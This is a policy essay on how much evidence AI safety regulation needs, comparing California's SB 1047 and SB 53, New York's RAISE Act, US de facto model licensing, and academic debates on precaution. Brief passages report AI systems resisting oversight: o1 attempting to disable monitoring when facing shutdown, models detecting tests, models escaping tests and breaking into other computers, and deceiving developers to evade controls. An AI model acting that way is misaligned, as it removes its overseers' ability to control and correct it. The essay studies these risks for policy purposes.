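Much of this growing evidence came from the developers. OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In one test, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its oversight in 5% of cases when led to believe that its operators were monitoring it and would shut it down. These results fit Newsom's request for a trajectory fairly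 well, but they come from tests, and the group noted that models can often tell when they are being tested.

Because companies hold so much of the evidence, the working group recommended measures that would bring it into the open:

- public information about developers' safety practices, security and testing before release;
- legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and for employees who report dangers;
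- a system for reporting incidents, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition of an incident at first;
- thresholds that match the purpose of each duty and that the state can update.

Like the impact assessments in Brazil's bill, these duties are much lighter than a ban and can produce the evidence for stricter rules. The group accepted that disclosure is often not enough without outside checks, and cited tobacco companies that had funded research to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. It did not propose a licence or a general ban on releasing dangerous models. Scholars still disagree about how much weight regulators should give to tests and forecasts.

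### SB 53 and "foreseeable and material" risk

Newsom signed Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill. Wiener's office had promoted the new bill by citing the working group's finding that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credits the group with "sound principles". It also mentions concern that AI systems could pose catastrophic risks unless companies develop them with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution".

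The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In addition, the model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
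- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The word "foreseeable" extends the law to disasters that have never happened, as it does in the EU AI Act. "Material" presumably excludes remote or trivial possibilities, much as the *Pfizer* judgment excluded hypothetical risks, but the law does not define the word. A developer whose tests show that a model can guide a beginner through most steps of making a pathogen would struggle to call the risk immaterial. The developer could probably do so safely if the only evidence were a philosopher's argument about future machines.

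The duties depend on a company's size as well as its models. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it before or at release and report critical safety incidents. Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors, protect model weights and manage the risks of internal use. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

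### Which duties survived

The table compares SB 1047, as the legislature passed it, with SB 53, as Newsom signed it.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training, with tests and shutdown conditions; published with redactions | Published framework for large developers, who choose most of its content |
| Risk assessment before release | Required, with records that allow others to repeat the tests | Large developers publish summaries of assessments made under their own framework |
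| Limit on release | No release or ordinary use if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None, apart from limits in the company's own framework |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; companies describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
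| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, mainly for employees who work on safety risks |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required of operators of large computing clusters | None |
| New oversight board | Nine members | None; an existing emergency agency receives reports |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm required |

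SB 53 kept the duties to write, publish and report in some form, but dropped those that directly limited what a company could build or release. It is therefore mostly process regulation. It can still restrict releases, because a company that breaks a promise in its framework also breaks the law. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that helps beginners make pathogens, the state can penalise it for releasing one. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to make that promise, and a company that has made it can drop it by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

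In explaining the differences between SB 1047 and SB 53, the weight of the duties and the opposition of the companies that would bear them seem to have mattered at least as much as the quality of the evidence. Evidence of dangerous abilities grew between the two bills, yet the duties became lighter. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue test that spares smaller companies. A crude threshold does matter less when the duties are light.

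The lack of an audit requirement supports this reading, since an audit would generate evidence and does not presume that a catastrophe is likely. In July 2025, an analysis of *SB 53* by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require them. Even so, TechNet, a technology trade group, was still asking for changes in September, according to a later analysis by the same committee.

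SB 53's definition of an incident also leaves out many near misses, a weakness it shares with the EU AI Act. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model's escape, the theft of its weights or a critical failure of its safeguards if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 generally requires a report only after a death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported hurt when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests in 2026, so the companies could argue that SB 53 did not require a report unless the models had also deceived them. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within three days. An escape from a laboratory is not a trivial event, although narrow reporting rules do keep trivial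 reports from overwhelming a small agency, a risk the working group had warned about.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one way, because it allows a penalty before anyone is hurt, while SB 1047's heaviest fines required harm or an imminent threat. For a model that cost $150 million to train, those fines could have reached $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum fine is less than one day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

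### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the proposed act set a narrower liability standard than California's. It required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is very difficult to show for a risk that is foreseeable but uncertain.

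Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no enforcement record yet.

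### The federal government becomes a gatekeeper

President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety early in his second term, and his administration resisted most new rules. It changed course in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to vet the most powerful new models. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had suggested testing models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. The feared harm had not happened on a large scale, but the model's ability to cause it was easy to demonstrate, unlike that of the models SB 1047 was written for.

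The first draft of an executive order would reportedly have asked companies to share models up to 90 days before release. Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would slow American companies in competing with China (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), it directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models more widely. The government may take up to 30 days to review a model, focusing on cyber capabilities and national security. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

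Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models. It probably had little choice, because it would have had to check every user's nationality to keep serving Americans. It restored the models on 1 July.

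On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration and warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

### Is this licensing?

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the government now licenses models in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework voluntary in name only. The framework is still formally voluntary. The order cites no statute that would allow mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose it without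 one. But a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best models under export controls has a strong reason to volunteer, so "de facto licensing" seems a fair description, although two cases are a small sample.

A licence normally comes with known criteria, but the framework's have not been made public. In July, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that its procedures, standards and definitions were not public. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to release it. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* includes an objection to classifying the details, because most laboratory staff have no security clearance and so cannot know how the system works.

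The government disclosed very little evidence for its action against Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it apparently acted on a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Transformer found no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind the decision, which it called "entirely arbitrary". A jailbreak can be good evidence of danger, but the public cannot tell how serious this one was. An urgent restriction would be reasonable if the jailbreak let any user obtain working attacks on hospital networks. If it only produced instructions already on the internet, the marginal risk would be close to zero.

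The European Commission's conditions for precaution do not bind the United States, but they offer a useful comparison, especially on review, proportionality and equal treatment. Anthropic got its models back after 19 days, so officials apparently reconsidered. But without published reasons, nobody outside the government can judge whether a milder step, such as requiring Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, would have been enough, or whether officials would have treated another company the same way. Transformer points out that the government already had a bad relationship with Anthropic, which makes the government's motive hard to determine. Courts can provide only limited oversight, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules on public comment and judicial review.

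The government's best defence is that publishing details of a security flaw may help attackers, and that a month of public consultation is useless against a danger that could appear overnight. This justifies keeping the jailbreak secret and acting before consulting, but not keeping the standards secret. A company can know that the government tests whether models can break into a power grid without seeing the test itself. A judge or an independent panel could also examine classified evidence in private. The more favourable Just Security article describes the planned government benchmark for cyber abilities as a sturdy basis for reviewing models, but one weakened by the decision not to make it binding.

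These measures were in some respects harsher than SB 1047, which Newsom had rejected partly for lack of evidence. Under that bill, the attorney general would have had to go to court to stop a release, and the developer could have defended itself with its published protocol and test records. The Supreme Court's benzene decision would require an agency to find a significant risk before issuing a safety rule under a similar statute. The federal government avoided both requirements by using export controls and informal pressure.

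### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but several attempts to use this power against state AI rules have not succeeded. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with rules the administration considered too burdensome.

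Neither executive order displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and pre-emption requires an act of Congress, a valid federal rule based on one, or a court ruling that state and federal law conflict. The June 2026 order does not create a conflict, since a company can let federal officials test a model and still publish a framework in California.

SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, and California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if that standard is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The confidential framework is very unlikely to qualify, because it is voluntary and concentrates on cyberattacks and national security. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without imposing its own duties, no general US law would require developers to publish how they handle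 the risk of losing control of a model.

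## Should regulators wait for evidence of harm?

Critics of SB 1047 wanted better evidence before California acted, and many researchers who support AI regulation in general agreed with them. Few of them thought governments should wait for a disaster before acting. The dispute is mostly about how much evidence governments need before imposing each kind of duty, and who should have to produce it.

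### A high standard for heavy commitments

Five days before Newsom vetoed the bill, seventeen AI researchers and policy scholars published the best-known argument for a high standard of evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argues that lawmakers who pursue "highly committal policy" should have strong evidence of the risks it addresses. A major law may do more harm than good if lawmakers misunderstand those risks. The paper also notes that nobody had solid evidence for the computing thresholds in the EU AI Act or in President Biden's order on AI.

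The group did not define "highly committal", but the term presumably covers a ban on releasing certain models and not a registry of capable models, which the group itself suggested. The group expected much riskier models in the near future and recommended watching for them with laboratory tests and incident reports, so it was not asking lawmakers to wait for injuries.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave the most detailed reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that the group's proposed milestones are too vague to act on. One milestone is a taxonomy of AI risks, but a large public database of such risks already existed, so it is unclear what would count as reaching that milestone. A company that opposes regulation could cite unfinished milestones for years to delay it.

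In July 2025 the same seventeen people and three others published a revised position. They did not repeat the demand for a high standard, and they wrote that policymakers should not stay idle while the evidence is thin. In 2024 they had largely left the content of transparency rules to further study. Now they wanted governments to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also acknowledged that tobacco companies had exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The two camps now largely agree on duties that produce evidence, though they may still disagree about bans and limits on release.

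### Marginal risk

Martin Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. He thought that discussion of those risks still consisted mostly of research questions and hypotheticals. His firm invests in AI companies, and Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that month, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias."

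Casado gave two examples of feared harms that largely did not occur. Many people considered OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, but companies have since sold far more powerful models with little effect on security. Before the 2024 US presidential election, commentators warned that deepfakes would distort the result, but he found no meaningful case of this. These examples fairly show that a plausible account of how harm could occur is not enough to predict that it will.

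"Marginal risk" has two meanings in this debate. Bommasani and colleagues use it in the usual sense, for the amount of risk AI adds, while Casado uses it for a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. Suppose a model lets one criminal make 10,000 convincing scam calls a day instead of 50. The added risk is very large, but fraud is an old class of crime, so under Casado's definition there might be no marginal risk. His firm, a16z, has kept the marginal-risk test. Its *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* says any new federal law should clearly define the marginal risks it targets.

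The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose a beginner with only a search engine has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure, and each new model raises that chance by two percentage points. If regulators compare each model only with the one before it, every increase looks small. Yet after ten releases the beginner's chance is 22%, eleven times what it was without AI. Regulators can avoid this problem by comparing every model with a fixed baseline from before the models existed, although that makes it harder to tell how much risk any one developer has added.

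Outsiders can study a released model to some extent, but only its developer can test it before release or decide who else may. If a law makes regulation depend on research into marginal risk but doesn't require anyone to do or allow that research, companies have a reason not to investigate.

### Probabilities without past data

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should give no weight to estimates such as a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of millions of houses, some of which have burned. There is no comparable record for advanced AI, so nobody can check whether a forecast of 10% is better than one of 0.1%, and putting a number on the risk makes speculation look like measurement. Narayanan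 and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but reply that governments have to set priorities and, for example, spend little on preparing for an alien invasion.

The lack of past data for estimating a risk's probability is a good reason to reject a ban supported mainly by a survey of experts' guesses. It is a much weaker objection to a duty that doesn't depend on a probability, such as the EU code's requirement to measure how often a model evades monitoring. It is also a reason to doubt confident reassurance, since nobody can show that the probability is negligible either. The objection applies best to extinction, because smaller harms, such as AI agents sending money to the wrong account, do build up a record once companies have to report them.

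Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out precaution, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that restrictions on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than restrictions on demonstrated ones, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists. Their preferred alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand an attack or accident. For example, hospitals can patch old software, which protects them whether or not the attacker uses AI. The institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes the same approach and makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right.

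Resilience is attractive because it is useful even if the feared AI attack never happens. But replacing hospital software takes years, so a government has to begin before it has clear evidence. That is still a form of precaution, though the cost falls on hospitals and taxpayers instead of AI developers, which may be the better policy.

### Restrictions that preserve uncertainty

Anthony Finkelstein, a software engineer and former UK Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, worries that early rules can stop people from finding out whether the rules were needed. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, written as prof serious (2026), he describes how uncertainty justifies a restriction that then prevents the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Engineers also build their products around a rule, so its effects can outlast it. Restrictions may also protect established companies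 by making it harder for new ones to find investors.

Finkelstein would rather set up an observatory with access to usage data and reports of incidents and near misses, and with enough engineers to interpret them. It would have a direct route to authorities that can quickly order changes or restrict a use. He would let them act on tests and near misses, before anyone suffers harm. He also exempts failures with "a credible technical basis" from his criticism, which is close to the definition of a foreseeable but uncertain risk.

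A ban can prevent regulators from getting the evidence they need to judge whether it is justified. If a government banned AI agents from making payments, nobody would learn how often they misdirect money. If it instead allowed payments of up to €100 and required companies to keep logs, evidence would accumulate while losses stayed small. A lack of rules can also prolong uncertainty, as it did when British officials cited the absence of evidence about BSE before the research had been done.

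The observatory could not work unless companies were required in advance to hand over data and report near misses, because some would not do so voluntarily. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems attack, even though the EU already has a regulator with the power to fine. The authorities would also need their emergency powers before the first emergency, because a legislature that starts drafting after an incident cannot act quickly. The EU took more than three years to turn its 2021 proposal for an AI Act into law.

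### How the evidence gets skewed

Casper and colleagues argue that regulators who wait for evidence will see a biased sample of the risks, partly because AI developers disclose problems selectively. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical decisions behind it, so other developers could not learn from them.

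Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, and they can check the result by counting insults. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or worse behaviour, which is harder to detect. A regulator that only counted insults would conclude that the problem was solved.

A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights and had advised against the final launch, but managers discounted the warnings because those flights had returned safely. Since managers already had evidence of the danger, the accident strongly supports reporting near misses but gives less support to acting without evidence.

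Researchers' interests influence what they study. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values related to performance far outnumbered user rights and ethical principles. They also note that the 2024 statement did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen signatories, including a vice president at Meta. The group later added a notice that some affiliations were missing and named them in its 2025 text.

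Most of these pressures lead people to underestimate harm, but some lead them to overestimate it. AI companies and wealthy donors also pay for research on extreme risks, and a frightening result gets more attention than a reassuring one. A biased sample is a reason to collect better evidence, but regulators can't infer from the bias how large the missing risks are.

### Does the tobacco comparison prove too much?

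To show how an industry can misuse calls for evidence, Casper and colleagues quote three without attribution and ask readers to guess the sources. The three sound alike, though one comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from the 2024 letter to Newsom by Lofgren and her colleagues. The paper ends by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the company's campaign. He called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

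Taken literally, Green's remark would discredit every request for proof, including reasonable ones. People also ask for evidence, in much the same words, about products that turn out to be harmless. Such requests don't come only from industries like tobacco. The EU courts also require scientific evidence for precautionary measures.

The two situations also differ in what people already knew. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor who testified a year later was disputing strong evidence about a product that was killing people. The critics of SB 1047 were discussing models that did not exist yet. The comparison fits a company that knows of a danger and hides it much better. It therefore supports disclosure duties and whistleblower protection, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

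### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because good ones produce the missing knowledge. For example, a government can require developers to register powerful models without first showing that any of them is dangerous.

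"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen regulatory objectives that would help produce evidence about AI risks. Governments would set up institutes to study AI. Developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, and have outsiders assess them too. They would document their security, computing power, shutdown procedures and plans for reducing risk, and monitor the systems after release. Regulators would receive the full documents, and the public would get a redacted version. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors. The list also includes labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports.

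Casper and colleagues then checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The totals below count their ratings, which date from February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Objectives met | Partly met or only proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

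Some of the ratings were generous. They count Brazil's AI bill as law, though only the Senate had passed it, and include EU duties that had not yet taken effect. Canada's four partial ratings are based on a bill that had lapsed a month earlier, when Parliament was prorogued. The US row is out of date because California and New York have since passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. No jurisdiction told its courts to compare developers' safety documents, although SB 1047 would have done so.

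### Are process duties really cheap?

Casper and colleagues consider the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", because the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for a register, but an independent risk assessment is more burdensome, since outside experts may need weeks of access to a model and to the staff who built it. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most burdensome of the proposed measures. But those companies are very rich, and their promises don't show that a start-up with twelve employees could do the same.

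The cost of regulating before harm is proven depends on the company, as the EU's own forecasts show. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. But a study prepared for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company without one. The cost of this process duty could decide whether a small company enters the market.

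Documents also have legal consequences. American lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because an injured person's lawyer may later obtain the record. Compulsory documentation prevents companies from following that advice, and a company that has to record a danger has a strong reason to fix it. Casper and colleagues regard this as one of the main benefits of their proposals. But it means that a process rule can change a product almost as much as a substantive rule would, so its supporters cannot also assume that it costs companies almost nothing.

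They have a better answer to the worry that paperwork will lead to stricter laws. They write that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers.

A larger concern is that the paperwork may not contain useful information. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument in use, but their real-world effects are rarely measured, and the report warned that governance could become symbolic. A regulator would have something to check if developers had to hand over test transcripts, but probably not if they only had to publish a statement of principles, even if that costs little.

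### The evidence dilemma

Regulators who act too early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls this choice the "evidence dilemma", now the standard term (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The United Nations panel describes the same problem and adds that evidence lags behind AI development.

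Waiting does not always improve the evidence about AI. Bengio and colleagues report that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A regulator that waits two years may therefore have more test results but less reason to trust them. Older results also go out of date as companies replace the models that were tested.

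The United Nations panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends testing models on long tasks in realistic settings, researching what happens inside them, and monitoring them continuously after release. These methods cost more than question-and-answer tests, and the panel thinks few organisations have invested enough in them. Some also require access to a model's internal workings, which only its developer can grant.

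At the report's launch, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This was his own political message, since the panel has no mandate to recommend policies and neither scientific report recommends early action. Neither acting early nor waiting is better in general, because the consequences of a mistake vary so much. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, for example, while a government can repeal a pointless reporting duty in a year.

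### What changed between 2024 and late 2026

Several risks that critics called speculative in 2024 have since become easier to judge, cyberattacks most of all. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in their operations, and that an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition.

Anthropic's Mythos model then provided much stronger evidence. According to the United Nations panel, advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. The developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. On a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, the best score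 rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

The FFmpeg result is close to the comparison Casado asked for, since it shows what a model can do that existing tools could not. It does not establish how much damage attackers will cause. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

Researchers have learned less about the risk that AI will help people make biological weapons. Several companies, including Anthropic, added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners do so. Bengio and colleagues add that AI systems can now give expert-level laboratory instructions. But failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and researchers do not know how much these obstacles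 hold people back. In July 2026 the United Nations panel concluded that AI was lowering the expertise required, but that the extent of the risk remained poorly understood.

The evidence on loss of control changed within months. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and in February they wrote that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. Since then, the RubyGems attack and the escapes from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that models can break into other organisations' computers. None of these incidents meets that definition, since people could still stop the models. No one yet knows whether a more capable model could keep going after its developer tried to shut it down.

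The evidence for other warnings is weaker. The United Nations panel reports that researchers counted 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, and someone cloned a head of state's voice for calls that discouraged people from voting in a primary. Nobody has shown that deepfakes decided a national election. Romania did annul a presidential election because of digital interference, but people still dispute how far a platform's promotion of one candidate was responsible.

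Not everyone who wanted strict rules in 2024 has been proved right. California did not adopt SB 1047's limits on release, and the mass casualties the bill was meant to prevent have not occurred. But waiting left the federal government with no public procedure for dealing with a model like Mythos, so it improvised with export controls when Mythos demonstrated its abilities. Most of the new evidence also came from tests that companies chose to run and publish.

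### Could liability replace early duties?

A government that lacks evidence can also leave the problem to the courts, which would make companies pay for the harm their products cause. Officials would not have to forecast that harm. This approach is attractive for foreseeable but uncertain risks because a developer stands to lose its own money if it underestimates them.

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four conditions that affect whether liability works better than regulation. They lead to quite different conclusions for a deleted database and an engineered disease.

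| Shavell's condition | An agent deletes a customer's database | A model helps someone make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer and the customer, which favours liability | The developer knows the model, but governments know more about weapons and who wants them |
| Can the company pay for the harm? | Usually | No company could pay for a pandemic |
| Would the victims sue? | Probably, since the customer knows whose agent did it | Perhaps not, since investigators may never learn which model helped |
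| Which system costs less to run? | Liability, because courts deal only with actual losses | Liability, but the saving is tiny beside the possible harm |

A company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, which weakens its incentive to be careful. Suppose a company worth $500 million has a product with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so a $2 million safeguard that removed the danger would be worth buying. But the company can lose at most $500 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000, and it would save money by skipping the safeguard. Compulsory insurance would help, though insurers struggle to price a risk without past data.

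Biased hiring lies between the two cases in the table. An employer or software company could usually afford the compensation, but rejected applicants rarely know they have a claim. Shavell concluded that governments should generally use liability and regulation together.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could often have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. For high-risk systems, the relevant duties were mainly those in the AI Act, so even this liability law depended on rules that applied before any harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of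 agreement.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly fills the gap. It covers software, including AI, in products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants do not have to prove carelessness. A company can usually escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence should be harder to use if researchers had already described the risk and knew how to test for it.

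People can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, and damage to their property or data, but not for discrimination, so victims of a biased hiring tool would have to rely on equality law.

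## Is precaution a coherent way to decide?

Cass Sunstein argues that governments can't follow a strong precautionary principle, though people who debate how much evidence AI regulation needs usually assume they can. Strong precaution requires action against uncertain threats, but regulation creates uncertain threats of its own, so he thinks the principle requires governments both to regulate and not to regulate. Defenders have some good replies, but most of them narrow the principle, and a regulator still has to compare the harm that different mistakes would cause.

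### Sunstein's paralysis objection

Sunstein (2005) argues in *Laws of Fear* that the principle is incoherent because there are risks on all sides of a social decision. He writes that it "forbids the very steps that it requires" (quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, 2018). For example, a government may restrict nuclear power because of a small risk of a serious accident. If power companies then burn more coal, people breathe dirtier air and the climate warms faster. If the possibility of serious harm is enough to rule out nuclear plants, it also rules out coal plants, but going without electricity would hurt people too.

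A regulator who had to avoid every uncertain risk of serious harm could not approve any way of handling an AI model that finds security flaws. If the developer releases the model, criminals can use it to attack hospitals. If the developer withholds it, hospitals lose a way to find and repair the flaws first. If the developer gives it only to hospitals, someone might steal it.

Many people still feel that the principle gives clear advice, and Sunstein attributes this to five habits of thought. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. They tend to assume that nature is benign, so they see new technology as the main source of danger. They worry about whatever comes easily to mind, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, and they overlook the side effects of solving one problem at a time. These habits probably influence debates on AI, since films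 have made rogue machines familiar and people don't notice the loss of a medicine that a banned model would have helped to discover. But the habits can also lead people to worry too little about a danger without precedent, because it does not come easily to mind.

The objection is strongest against a rule that any conceivable harm can trigger, and few laws contain such a rule. EU courts reject hypothetical risks as grounds for precaution, and Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration covers only serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein himself accepts that it makes sense to spend money guarding against a small chance of disaster, as governments do with terrorism.

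Critics of the precautionary principle say that weak precaution is trivial and strong precaution contradicts itself. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel (2015) calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He shows that requiring a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies is not enough to remove the contradiction, because there may be equally good evidence that the precaution does harm. Suppose a regulator must act on any serious danger that laboratory tests have demonstrated. Tests show that a model can find flaws that would let criminals shut down a hospital, so the regulator must restrict it. Other tests show that the model finds flaws the hospital's own staff had missed, so restricting it is also dangerous.

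Steel also argues that a precaution should be judged by its plausible and serious side effects as well as by the danger that prompted it. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection, for example, the growth of resistant bacteria should count too. Steel does not think side effects can be set aside on the grounds that people have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to prevent it. Regulating is also an action, so a government that bans a useful product causes harm itself.

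### Choosing by the worst case

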